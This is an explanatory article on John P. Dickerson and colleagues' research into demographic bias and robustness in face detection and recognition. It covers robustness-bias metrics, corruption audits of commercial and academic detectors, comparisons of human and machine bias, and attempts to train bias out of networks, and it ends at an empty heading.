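# John P. Dickerson's research on demographic bias and robustness in face detection and recognition

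## Face analysis and the idea of unequal robustness

Face-analysis software finds faces in images, matches them to people, or estimates traits such as age. John P. Dickerson, a computer scientist then at the University of Maryland, co-wrote a series of papers between 2020 and 2023 on whether such software fails more often for some groups of people than others. Much of the series concerns robustness, meaning how consistent a system's output stays when noise, blur or deliberate tampering alters its input.

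Dickerson's research centers on practical economic problems such as kidney exchange. According to his University of Maryland *Featured Faculty* profile, he was also chief scientist of Arthur AI, a company that monitors machine-learning models. The 2023 paper lists both Maryland and Arthur AI as his affiliations. He became chief executive of the open-source AI company Mozilla.ai in mid-March 2025, as he said in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025). Mozilla's current list of Mozilla.ai's leaders does not include him.

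Dickerson's collaborators led most of the papers. Vedant Nanda and Samuel Dooley contributed equally to the earliest, *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), which they wrote with Sahil Singla, Soheil Feizi and Dickerson for a March 2021 conference. Dooley was also first author of the audits of face detectors, the comparison of recognition software with people, and the 2023 search for fairer network designs. Dickerson supervised Dooley's doctorate, and three of the studies are chapters in Dooley's 2022 thesis proposal, *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*. Valeriia Cherepanova led a study of attempts to train bias out of neural networks.

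### From image to match

Face recognition, the matching of a face to a person, starts with face detection. A detector locates the faces in an image, usually by drawing a box around each, but does not identify them. If it misses a face, the later steps cannot recognize that face.

The software crops the detected face and passes it to a neural network called the backbone, which turns the image into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, often 512. A well-trained backbone produces similar embeddings for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people, so the software can compare faces by measuring the distance between their embeddings. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it reports a match if the distance between two embeddings is below a set threshold. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it compares one embedding with every embedding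 in a gallery and ranks them by distance.

To train a backbone, engineers temporarily attach an extra part called the head. The head holds one reference direction for each person in the training set, and training adjusts the network until each photograph's embedding is closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's. Two widely used heads, CosFace and ArcFace, make this test stricter. For example, a photograph's embedding might lie 40 degrees from the right person's direction and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. The cosines of those angles are 0.77 and 0.50, and a higher cosine means a closer match, so the photograph already passes the original test. CosFace subtracts a margin from the right person's cosine, and a common margin of 0.35 lowers it to 0.42. ArcFace adds a margin to the angle instead, and a common margin of about 29 degrees lowers the cosine to 0.36. Both results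 are below 0.50, so training keeps moving the embedding toward the right person's direction, and each person's photographs form a tighter cluster.

Engineers discard the head after training because most of the people the system is used on were not in the training set, and the head has no direction for them. Its effect on the backbone's weights remains, however, and the choice of head is one of the options in the 2023 architecture study.

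### What earlier audits had measured

Two audits shaped the field that Dickerson's group entered. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two standard collections of face images using the Fitzpatrick scale, dermatologists' six-step classification of skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one collection and 86.2 percent of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a collection balanced by gender and skin type and used it to test three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother and Ngan (2019) extended the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which cover verification and identification, to demographic groups. Most of the algorithms varied across groups in their ability to match two images of the same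 person, according to the NIST release in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019).

Both audits measured errors on unaltered images. Neither altered the photographs step by step to see which group's results would change first. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because two groups can have identical error rates on unaltered images even when much smaller alterations would cause errors for one of them.

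### Defining robustness bias

Nanda and colleagues defined this possibility for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each category, separated by decision boundaries. A small disturbance can move an image near a boundary into a different category, but not an image far from any boundary. Many boundaries can produce the same accuracy on a given set of images, so we can't infer from accuracy how close a group's images are to a boundary.

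On their definition, a classifier shows robustness bias on a dataset if the members of some group lie significantly closer to a decision boundary, or significantly farther from one, than everyone else does. The group may be a demographic one or simply a category of object. Write d(x) for the distance from image x to the nearest boundary, and t for the size of the disturbance. The bias for group P is then

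RB(P, t) = | Pr[d(x) > t, given x in P and correctly classified] − Pr[d(x) > t, given x not in P and correctly classified] |

It is the absolute difference between the share of the group's correctly classified images that the disturbance cannot make the model misclassify and the same share for everyone else.

A toy dataset of round points and crosses illustrates the idea. The first classifier sorts every point correctly, so it would pass any audit based on accuracy. But a disturbance of size t can push 70 percent of the round points across the classifier's boundary and only 30 percent of the crosses. The shares that cannot be pushed across are therefore 30 and 70 percent, and RB is |0.3 − 0.7| = 0.4. A second classifier with a different boundary also sorts every point correctly, but the same disturbance can push 30 percent of each group across, so RB is zero. In this example, removing the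 bias does not reduce accuracy.

RB depends on the choice of t, and its absolute value hides which group is worse off. The experiments therefore use a second score, σ (sigma). It is based on a curve for each group that shows, for every value of t, the share of images that are correctly classified and farther than t from a boundary. σ compares the area under one group's curve with the area for the other groups. A negative σ means that the group is less robust than the rest.

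The two measures treat misclassified images differently. RB leaves them out, whereas the curves behind σ divide by everyone in the group, so a misclassified image counts as having no safe distance. Under σ, a group with lower accuracy will therefore tend to score as less robust even if its correctly classified images lie just as far from the boundary as other people's. This makes no difference in the toy case, where accuracy is perfect, but it could on real faces.

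### Estimating the distance

In a simple model such as multinomial logistic regression, which separates categories with straight boundaries, a formula gives d(x) exactly. Deep networks have boundaries too irregular for d(x) to be computed directly, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower bounds on it.

The upper estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary comes from adversarial attacks, algorithms that search for a small change to an image that flips the classifier's answer. If an attack succeeds, the boundary can be no farther from the original image than the altered image is. It may be nearer, because the attack may not have found the smallest change that works. The authors used two such attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

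They used randomized smoothing to estimate robustness from below. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's outputs over them, which creates a smoothed classifier. The smoothed outputs can be used to calculate a radius around the image within which the smoothed classifier's answer will, with high probability, stay the same. This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, so they caution against reading much into comparisons between the two methods.

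They checked both methods against exact distances in logistic regression. For each of 151 groups across five image datasets, they compared the sign of the estimated σ with the sign of the exact one. The signs matched for 125 groups (83 percent) with each attack and for 101 (67 percent) with randomized smoothing; chance would give about 75. The attacks are thus a fairly good guide to which groups are worse off, and smoothing is a rough one. However, 130 of the 151 groups were categories in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures mostly of animals and objects, so the agreement rates are weak evidence about demographic groups.

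Deep networks have no exact answer to check the methods against, so the best available test is whether the methods agree with each other. The two attacks gave the same sign in 708 of 755 comparisons. This agreement is reassuring, but the attacks are similar and could share an error. Smoothing agreed with the attacks about 73 percent of the time on UTKFace, the dataset with the most demographic labels, but only 54 percent of the time on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100.

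### Results on photographs of people

UTKFace is a set of face photographs labeled by age, gender and race. Nanda and colleagues trained six networks on it. Five were standard designs already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and the sixth was a small network trained from scratch. Images labeled Black were less robust than the rest in every model, as were images of people aged 40 to 60. Images labeled Asian and those of children up to 15 tended to be more robust. In one example, disturbances of the same size changed the predicted label for a photograph of a Black woman but not for one of a white man.

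The networks predicted age groups rather than detecting or recognizing faces, so the result does not establish that a face detector or a passport gate would show the same gap. The authors consider guessing age from a face a flawed task in itself and the race and gender labels reductive, and they used the dataset to demonstrate that robustness bias can occur. The networks put only 66 to 71 percent of test images into the right one of five age groups, so differences in accuracy may have contributed to the differences in σ.

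These tests also differ from ordinary use. An attack is designed to alter an image in the most damaging direction, while the noise from a dim room or a cheap camera has no particular direction. Closeness to a decision boundary makes errors from everyday noise more plausible, but it is indirect evidence. The later detector audits tested everyday disturbances directly.

Dickerson and his co-authors attribute the bias to both the data and the model. Some groups were either more robust in every network or less robust in every network, which suggests to them that the distribution of the images makes those groups easier or harder to disturb, whatever boundary a network learns. Other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25 and those over 60, were more robust in some networks and less robust in others. Even when the direction of the gap was the same, its size could differ a great deal between networks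 trained on the same photographs, which the data alone cannot explain.

The argument about the model seems secure, but the argument about the data is somewhat weaker. Five of the six networks shared ImageNet pretraining as well as the UTKFace photographs, so a pattern common to those five could come from either dataset.

The authors do attribute some of the bias to this earlier training. After one pass through UTKFace, the five pre-trained networks already showed differences between groups, while the small network trained from scratch showed almost none. They conclude that pre-trained networks start with biases that can persist through later training. The comparison is suggestive, but the small network's predictions were still close to random after one pass, so it would have shown little bias anyway. The pre-trained networks had also been trained on the UTKFace images once by then, so some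 of their early bias may have come from those images.

Nanda and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by adding an estimate of RB to the quantity that training minimizes, so that a network was penalized for unequal distances as well as for wrong answers. To make the penalty computable, they estimated each distance as if the network were linear around the image. Networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 and on UTKFace split by race showed smaller differences between groups. They did not present this as a solution, and wanted mitigation to be worked out for particular applications with the people concerned. One reason for caution is that RB falls just as much when the more robust group moves toward the boundary as when the less robust group moves away from it.

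## Testing face detectors on corrupted images

Nanda and colleagues had tested age-estimation networks with image disturbances designed to cause errors. Dickerson's group next tested face detectors with everyday disturbances such as blur, noise and snow, in three papers. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) audited services sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared those services with three academic detectors. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) combined the two studies for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

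### Images and detectors

The images came from four collections. Adience (14,919 images) and UTKFace (22,105) mostly show one cropped, centered face. MIAP (8,194), which Google released in 2021, shows whole scenes, sometimes with several people. Casual Conversations (21,444), which Facebook released the same year, consists of videos of actors who had agreed to take part, and the researchers used one frame from each video. The actors stated their age and gender, while in the other collections annotators or algorithms judged both from the picture. Only Casual Conversations has labels for lighting and for skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers split into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI). They took at most 1,500 images from each combination of traits so that the most common groups would not dominate.

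They then altered every image with 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test for image classifiers. The corruptions imitate problems such as grain from low light, a moving camera, fog, frost on the lens and heavy JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of every image. Together with the 66,662 originals, this made 5,066,312 images. The team sent them all to Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud between 19 and 29 May 2021, so the results apply to the services as they were then. The experiment cost about $17,500.

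The three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face, ranked near the top of WIDER FACE, the most widely used face detection benchmark, and their code and trained weights were public. The January 2022 comparison left out Casual Conversations because that collection's license might forbid altering the images. The merged paper has results for all six detectors on all four collections.

### Two ways to measure a change

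The researchers treated each detector's output on the clean image as correct and measured how much corruption changed it. They did this partly because few datasets have both demographic labels and hand-drawn boxes around the faces. They also wanted to isolate the effect of the corruption. A comparison with hand-drawn boxes would have also counted mistakes the detector already made on the clean image.

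In the 2021 audit, a corrupted version of an image counted as an error if the detector found a different number of faces in it than in the original. An image's corruption error is the share of its 75 corrupted versions that are errors, so an image with 9 errors has a corruption error of 12 percent. A group's rate is the average across its images.

The number of detected faces can stay the same even when a detector draws a box in the wrong place, or misses a real face and marks a lamp instead. To see how much this mattered, Dooley and colleagues drew boxes by hand on 772 randomly chosen images. They found a correlation of 0.91 between the count measure and one based on the position of the boxes, and judged the count good enough.

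The merged paper used average precision, which takes position into account. The overlap between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A box matches the original if the overlap reaches a threshold, and the final score is an average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose an image has one face, and blur shifts the detector's box so that its overlap with the original box is 0.72. The new box passes the five thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70 and fails the other five, so the blurred image scores 0.5, although the count measure would record no error.

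Neither measure counts it as an error when a detector misses a face in the clean image and in every corrupted copy, because the result has not changed. A detector that missed one group's faces more often in ordinary photographs would therefore not be penalized for those misses. The 2021 paper reports error rates far below 1 percent on clean images, and if that is true for every group, the omission is small. It would matter more in crowded or badly framed pictures.

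### Gaps in the commercial services

Corruption had a large effect on all three services. Even in the best combination of service and collection, the face count changed in 7 percent of corrupted images. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly toward its subject, degraded detection most on Casual Conversations and MIAP. The table shows the main differences between groups, with all three services combined.

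| Groups compared | Collection | Corruption error | Gap in points | Relative increase | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter and darker skin | Casual Conversations | 8.5% and 9.7% | 1.2 | 15% | 1.10 |
| Bright and dim light | Casual Conversations | 7.8% and 12.5% | 4.7 | 60% | 2.08 |
| Feminine- and masculine-presenting | MIAP | 13.7% and 15.4% | 1.7 | 12% | 1.19 |
| Feminine- and masculine-presenting | Adience | 18.8% and 19.8% | 1.0 | 5% | 1.08 |
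| Women and men | Casual Conversations | 8.9% and 9.6% | 0.7 | 8% | 1.13 |

The odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of no error. An error rate of 9.7 percent gives odds of 0.107 and a rate of 8.5 percent gives 0.093, so the unadjusted odds ratio for skin type is about 1.16. The ratios in the table differ because they come from regressions that also account for the other traits, the type of corruption and the service.

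The same gap can sound large or small depending on the figure used. Darker-skinned people had 15 percent more errors, or 12 more per thousand corrupted images. According to the 2021 paper's summary, masculine-presenting people on MIAP were 20 percent more error-prone, a figure repeated in the trade publication Biometric Update's *Algorithmic schmutz hurts detection of male face more than female*. The raw rates differ by only 12 percent, and the higher number appears to be the odds ratio of 1.19, rounded up.

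The raw gap between skin types also partly reflects lighting. By the paper's image counts, 36 percent of the frames of darker-skinned people were dimly lit, compared with 21 percent for lighter-skinned people. Given the error rates for bright and dim images, that imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 0.7 points, more than half of the 1.2 observed. A difference remains after adjustment, but it is smaller than the raw rates suggest.

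In bright light, the odds ratio between darker and lighter skin was 1.09. In dim light it fell to 1.03, and in the merged paper, which used average precision, the skin-type gap disappeared in dim light. Gaps between age groups and between men and women also narrowed. Neither skin-type group benefited, because dim light raised error rates for both.

The gap in errors between darker- and lighter-skinned people was widest among men aged 19 to 45, with 27 errors on darker-skinned men for every 20 on lighter-skinned men. Dooley and colleagues found significantly more errors for darker skin in every group except women aged 45 to 64.

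Detectors made more errors on older people in every dataset. On Adience, the odds of an error were 31 percent higher for people over 60 than for infants up to two. On MIAP, the odds were 38 percent higher overall for the oldest group than for the youngest, and Amazon's service showed a 145 percent increase in error for the oldest people. The effect was smaller on Casual Conversations and UTKFace, where errors rose by 2 to 3 percent with each decade of age.

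Nearly all these differences are statistically significant, but with millions of images even a trivial difference will be significant. The regression for Casual Conversations has 4.9 million observations from only 21,444 frames. Corrupted copies of the same frame tend to fail together, so a calculation that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. The raw rates are a better guide to whether a difference matters in practice.

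### Results for all six detectors

Across the merged paper's 24 pairings of a detector with a collection, Dooley and colleagues found a bias against masculine-presenting people in 19, a bias against feminine-presenting people in four, and no difference in one. The oldest group was always less robust than middle-aged people. All six detectors were less robust on darker skin, but only Casual Conversations allowed this comparison, so the finding is based on one set of actors. Dim light made every detector except YOLO5Face less robust.

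The gender gaps were consistent but mostly small. In the January comparison, an odds ratio above 1 means the detector did better on feminine-presenting people. The ratios for the three academic detectors ran from 0.96 to 1.05 on Adience, from 0.97 to 1.12 on UTKFace and from 1.07 to 1.15 on MIAP. All the differences were statistically significant, but Dooley and colleagues called those on Adience and UTKFace "very, very small". The age gaps were larger. Between middle-aged people and the oldest group, the ratios ran from 1.10 to 1.66 on Adience and UTKFace, the two cropped collections, and reached 2.85 for MogFace and 3.34 for YOLO5Face on MIAP.

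Age may also explain part of the gender result on MIAP. The sample had 748 images of older masculine-presenting people and 209 of older feminine-presenting people, so a detector that does worse on older people will also appear to do worse on masculine-presenting people. The commercial services still showed a gender gap in the 2021 regressions, which adjusted for age. The odds ratios in the 2022 papers compare the two gender groups without that adjustment, and for MogFace and YOLO5Face the age effect is big enough to account for much of the difference.

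The direction of the gender gap surprised the researchers, because studies of face recognition usually find more errors for women. They suggest that hair may be responsible. If feminine-presenting people tend to have more of it, their heads take up more of the picture and may be easier to detect. The researchers could not test this, because the reference data for face detection cover only the face, not the whole head. A 2021 result is consistent with size affecting detection, but it does not show that hair causes the gap. On MIAP, excluding people labeled as young, the error rate was 19.9 percent for people whose gender the annotators could not judge, and the paper suggests that their faces may have been small or partly hidden.

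### Commercial and academic detectors

The comparison was meant to test the companies' promises. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all acknowledged demographic bias as a problem after *Gender Shades*. They also had far more money than the researchers who built the academic detectors, and those researchers had made no attempt at fairness. If the companies' efforts had worked, their services should have shown smaller demographic gaps than the academic detectors.

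In January 2022 the abstract concluded that commercial models were "always as biased or more biased than an academic model". There were six comparisons, for gender and age on three collections. In four, some academic detector had a smaller gap than every commercial service, and in the other two the best academic detector tied with a commercial one. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because the best academic detector varied. TinaFace had the smallest gender gap on Adience and MogFace on MIAP, while YOLO5Face had the smallest age gap on Adience and UTKFace. The body of the paper reported no systematic difference between commercial and academic detectors.

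The merged paper dropped the stronger claim. With Casual Conversations added, a commercial detector was the most biased for skin type and lighting, and for gender on Adience and UTKFace. An academic detector was the most biased for gender on Casual Conversations and for age on all the other datasets. Dooley and colleagues concluded that the size of the gaps did not differ systematically between commercial and academic detectors, which is the better reading of the data. The result still counts against the companies, since their services were no fairer than detectors built without regard to fairness, but it does not show that commercial development makes bias worse.

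A detector with a small gender gap can still perform poorly. On Adience, TinaFace failed men and women almost equally often and had the smallest gender gap, but its average precision was by far the lowest, at 54.9 percent, against 82.5 to 87.6 percent for the commercial services. MogFace did best, at 92.8 percent, though the researchers could not rule out that its released version had been trained on some of the test images. As a group, the commercial services were more robust than the academic detectors on all four collections.

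The researchers acknowledged the limits of their method. They tested artificial corruptions, which only approximate the effects of real fog or a cheap camera, and they did not test deliberate attacks. They also did not look for the causes of their results, and they had little chance of finding any for the commercial services because they could not see the training data or the models.

### Requests and replies

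Dooley and colleagues asked companies to fund and work with academic research on noise and bias, and to give researchers at least partial access to their systems, including their methods for assembling datasets. They asked NIST, whose face recognition tests already covered noise and demographic differences separately, to consider testing the two together. They asked regulators to make more use of independent audits, and cited as a model Washington State's Senate Bill 6281, which they describe as enacted. The passage they quote would require a company to produce a plan to fix any material unfair difference between groups that independent testing had found.

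Tracy Pizzo Frey, then head of responsible AI at Google Cloud, called the 2021 audit "a great example of a novel assessment" in VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google*. She said such tests help Google improve its service, and she did not dispute the findings or promise a particular change. VentureBeat quoted nobody from Amazon or Microsoft, but Amazon's research site lists a 2022 paper on the same problem, *Enhancing fairness in face detection in computer vision systems*, by Yang, Gupta and colleagues.

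### Tests since 2022

Newer datasets address some of the weaknesses of the audits. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) present FHIBE, a Sony AI collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects gave informed consent and reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns. The photographs come from 785 camera models and a range of real weather and lighting, so their quality varies naturally. The team tested existing models on eight specialized tasks, including face detection.

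Across these tasks, Xiang and colleagues found lower performance for older people, which they list among "previously undocumented biases", although the Maryland audit had documented it four years earlier, at least for face detection. In *FHIBE*, a post about the benchmark, the team adds that models tended to perform better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though the results varied by model and task. The benchmark and the audit used very different methods, so their agreement on age and skin type is useful, but it does not confirm the size of the gaps for any one detector.

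*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) most directly checks what the audits overlook, the faces that a detector never finds. It labels 16,256 images from WIDER FACE by perceived ethnicity and sex. WIDER FACE already has boxes around its faces, so any face the detector doesn't find counts as a miss. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues chose ethnicity over skin tone, which Yang and colleagues had used on the same benchmark, partly because lighting changes how skin looks. Barack Obama, for example, appears twice in the collection with visibly different skin tones.

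Moussi and colleagues trained the YOLOv5 detector on these images and measured its recall, the share of real faces that it found. Recall was clearly lowest for Black people. It was also slightly lower for men (0.730) than for women (0.760), a difference in the same direction as in the Maryland results. They note that earlier studies of face detection disagree about the effect of sex but agree that detectors do worse on darker-skinned people.

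The team could also change the training data and measure the effect, which the audits of finished products could not do. When they left Black people out of the training set, recall for Black faces was 0.835, compared with 0.857 when they left out Asian people and 0.865 when they left out Indian people. Representation in the training data therefore makes some difference. But the gap was there even when the training set included everyone, and leaving out Asian or Indian people did not lower recall for those groups in the same way, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole cause. A single annotator assigned all the labels, and the team had removed the blurriest, smallest and most hidden faces, on which the Maryland audits suggest detectors would have the most trouble.

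## Bias in face recognition: comparison with people and attempts to train it away

After a detector finds a face, recognition software tries to match it to the right person. Without the software, a border officer or detective does the matching, so judging the software's bias partly means comparing it with human bias. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) gave people and software the same questions. Psychologists had known for decades that people recognize faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races, as Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) explain in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*. But Dooley and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared the size of human and machine bias.

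### Faults in the standard datasets

Dickerson and his colleagues planned to use LFW and CelebA, two widely used collections of photographs of well-known people, but found errors in both that would have distorted the results.

Some people appeared under two spellings of their name, such as the footballer Mesut Özil, who was also listed as "Mesut Zil". If software correctly matches photographs filed under the two spellings, the match counts as an error. Nearly all these splits involved non-Western names, so they could make software look less accurate on some ethnic groups than it is. Other labels merged different people. CelebA listed both Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones as "Zoe Lister", so mistaking one for the other would count as a success.

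The same photograph also often appeared several times with a different crop or compression, so the software could be tested on matching a picture to itself. Other pairs showed a person in the same clothes at the same red-carpet event. Such easy pairs raise accuracy, and if they are more common for one group, they create a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

The researchers checked the images and labels by hand to produce InterRace, a dataset of 7,447 images of 2,545 people. Eight raters judged each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the most common answer became the label. The dataset still has more than twice as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people and nearly twice as many men as women, so the team drew a balanced set of questions from it.

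### People and software on the same questions

Each identification question showed one photograph and nine candidates. One candidate was the same person, and the other eight shared that person's gender and skin type. Each verification question showed two photographs, with an even chance that they were of the same person. The team wrote 78 questions of each kind for every combination of gender and the six skin types, then removed those that could be answered from clothing or background, leaving 901 identification and 905 verification questions.

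The human participants were 545 US residents from an online survey panel, not recruited for any expertise. Each answered 36 identification and 72 verification questions. The team also trained six academic models on CelebA photographs of 9,277 other people, combining three network designs with the CosFace and ArcFace heads. They tested Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure on both tasks, and Megvii's Face++ on verification only.

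Participants correctly answered 68.3 percent of identification questions and 78.9 percent of verification questions. The academic models scored 92.5 and 94.1 percent, respectively. Guessing would give 11 percent on identification and 50 percent on verification, so the two tasks' scores are not directly comparable.

| Task | People shown | Participants | Academic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Darker-skinned women | 55.5% | 89.9% |
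| Identification | Darker-skinned men | 73.1% | 94.1% |
| Identification | Lighter-skinned women | 67.2% | 91.3% |
| Identification | Lighter-skinned men | 78.3% | 94.7% |
| Verification | Darker-skinned women | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Verification | Darker-skinned men | 80.1% | 94.7% |
| Verification | Lighter-skinned women | 78.7% | 94.9% |
| Verification | Lighter-skinned men | 83.1% | 94.9% |

Participants were less accurate on women and on darker-skinned people in both tasks. They did somewhat better on people who resembled them, by 4.7 percent on identification when both gender and skin type matched, but every group of participants was more accurate on men. The models were also less accurate on women, but their skin-type gap was less clear. On identification, the gap between the lighter and darker halves of the scale was not statistically significant, but the gap between the two lightest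 and the two darkest types was.

Dooley and colleagues concluded that human and machine bias were similar in size because the confidence intervals for the odds ratios overlapped. On verification, human participants' odds of a correct answer were 1.39 times as high for men as for women, with a 95 percent interval of 1.33 to 1.46. For the academic models, the ratio was 1.28, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.61. The overlap does not establish that the biases are equal, because the models' interval is wide enough that they could be much less biased than people or somewhat more biased.

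The answer also depends on how one measures bias. On identification, participants were wrong about women 38.6 percent of the time and about men 24.3 percent of the time. The models' error rates were about 9.4 percent for women and 5.6 percent for men. Both participants and models had 1.6 to 1.7 times the error rate on women that they had on men, but the gap was 14 percentage points for the participants and only 4 for the models. Replacing these participants with these models would therefore leave the ratio about the same, but would lower the error rate by more percentage points for women than for men.

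The result provides little information about the best commercial software of the time. Amazon's and Megvii's services scored above 97.3 percent, so they each made at most about 24 errors on the 905 verification questions, too few to reveal any but a very large gap. Azure was less accurate, scoring 82.9 percent on identification, and had a gender gap like that of the academic models. Software that is highly accurate on one test may still be biased on a harder one. In the four algorithms that Cavazos and colleagues tested, the gap between East Asian and white faces grew as the comparisons became more difficult.

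The result also provides little evidence about trained face examiners, who might be more or less biased than survey participants. Dooley and colleagues warned against applying the result to examiners and proposed testing police officers and forensic examiners next.

### Penalizing unequal errors

Training face recognition software on more women than men may not be enough to make it as accurate on women. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used CelebA data in which 56 percent of the people were women. When tested on people who were new to it, the larger network, ResNet-152, correctly identified 94.9 percent of men's photographs and 90.7 percent of women's.

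They then tried to train the gap away by changing the quantity that training minimizes. Training normally reduces the average loss L, a number that falls as the network's answers improve. The equal-loss objective adds a penalty for any difference between the groups:

L + α |L_women − L_men|

Here L_women and L_men are the average losses for each gender, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the loss is 0.5 for women and 0.3 for men, with equal numbers of each. L is then 0.4, and with α = 1 the total is 0.6. If the men's loss rises to 0.5, the penalty disappears and the total falls to 0.5. Training can therefore lower the total by making the network worse at recognizing men, without making it better at recognizing women.

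Something similar happened with the smaller network, ResNet-18. With α = 1, its accuracy on the training photographs fell from 97.7 to 32.8 percent for men and from 94.7 to 34.1 percent for women. That nearly removed the training gap, but the gap on new people narrowed only from 4.6 to 4.0 points. With α = 3, the network was useless because it identified none of the training photographs of men or women.

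Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which what a network learns from its training data does not carry over to new data. Large networks can fit their training photographs almost perfectly. Without any penalty, ResNet-152 correctly classified 99.3 percent of the training photographs of men and 98.2 percent of those of women, so the penalty had little inequality to reduce, although the gap was larger on new photographs. A strong penalty does change the network, but it can equalize the losses on the training photographs without making the network better at recognizing other women.

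The researchers also considered that the fairness might have been in the head and not in the backbone, because training measures the losses through the head, which engineers later discard. They kept the head and tested it on new photographs of the people in the training set. The gap was no smaller, which suggests that discarding the head is not the main cause. Discarding it could still add to the problem for people outside the training set, for whom the head cannot be used.

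Two variants did little better. The first calculated the penalty on a tenth of the photographs, which the researchers had kept out of the recognition training. A small penalty reduced ResNet-18's gap on new people from 4.8 points to 4.3, but a larger one increased it to 6.0. The second trained the network at each step on whichever gender had the higher loss. This removed the gap on the training photographs but only reduced it from 4.6 points to 4.2 on new people.

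### Three other corrections

The team tried three further methods. The table gives ResNet-152's accuracy on new people. Information removal has its own baseline because it adds layers to the network.

| Training method | Men | Women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 |
| Equal-loss penalty, α = 1 | 93.3% | 89.9% | 3.4 |
| Flipping 30% of men's labels | 94.9% | 91.8% | 3.1 |
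| Flipping 50% of men's labels | 93.2% | 91.4% | 1.8 |
| Larger margin for women | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 |
| Extra layers, no information removal | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 |
| Removal by altering men's features | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 |
| Removal by altering women's features | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 |

Label flipping deliberately mislabels some of the training data for the group that the model recognizes more accurately, in this case men. The researchers gave a random share of men's photographs the names of other men and left the women's labels alone. They expected this to reduce accuracy on men, but flipping 30 percent of the men's labels left it unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on women. Flipping 50 percent narrowed the gap further, mostly because accuracy on men fell. This was the most successful of the methods, but the paper gives no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point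 may be due to chance.

The second method raises CosFace's margin for women from the usual 0.35 to 0.75 and leaves it unchanged for men. The larger margin is meant to tighten the clusters of women's photographs. On new photographs of people in the training set, the gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4, but on new people it nearly doubled, from 4.2 to 8.1. The larger margin tightened the clusters for women in the training set, while photographs of other women became slightly more scattered.

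The third method is meant to remove gender from the embedding. The extra layers alter the embedding, and a second network, the discriminator, predicts gender from it. The layers are trained to preserve identity while making the discriminator give the same answer for everyone. The discriminator was right 97 percent of the time before removal, and no better than chance when the penalty was strong enough. But recognition accuracy fell most for the gender whose features the layers had to disguise. Disguising men's features narrowed the gap by making recognition worse for both genders, and disguising women's features widened it.

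A correction for one trait can also increase bias on another, a problem known as fairness gerrymandering. Cherepanova and colleagues found an example in chest X-rays. For one lung condition, the equal-loss penalty cut the difference between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016 on AUC, an accuracy score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but differences between age groups grew. The test set had only 234 images, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the face network with the larger margin for women showed a similar pattern. Dark-skinned people appeared in 6.3 percent of the images it newly got wrong and 3.8 percent of those it newly got right.

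### Adjusting only the last layer

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) responded with *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. They trained a network normally, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer with a fairness penalty on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Because the retraining adjusts so few weights, the network has less capacity to overfit the penalty.

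They tested this on CelebA with a network that classified people's hair as blond or not blond. When they applied the penalty to the whole network, the accuracy gap between men and women was zero on the training data but 4.9 points on new images. Retraining only the last layer reduced the gap on new images to 0.3 points, and accuracy fell from 91.4 to 90.0 percent. Balanced data accounted for much of the reduction, since retraining the last layer on it without the penalty brought the gap down to 2.0 points.

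This is good evidence that a fairness penalty can work in a deep network, but not that it can work in face recognition. A hair-color classifier still uses its last layer after training because the categories "blond" and "not blond" also apply to new people. In face recognition, engineers discard the last layer, called the head, so any correction made there is lost.

### Bias in deployed systems

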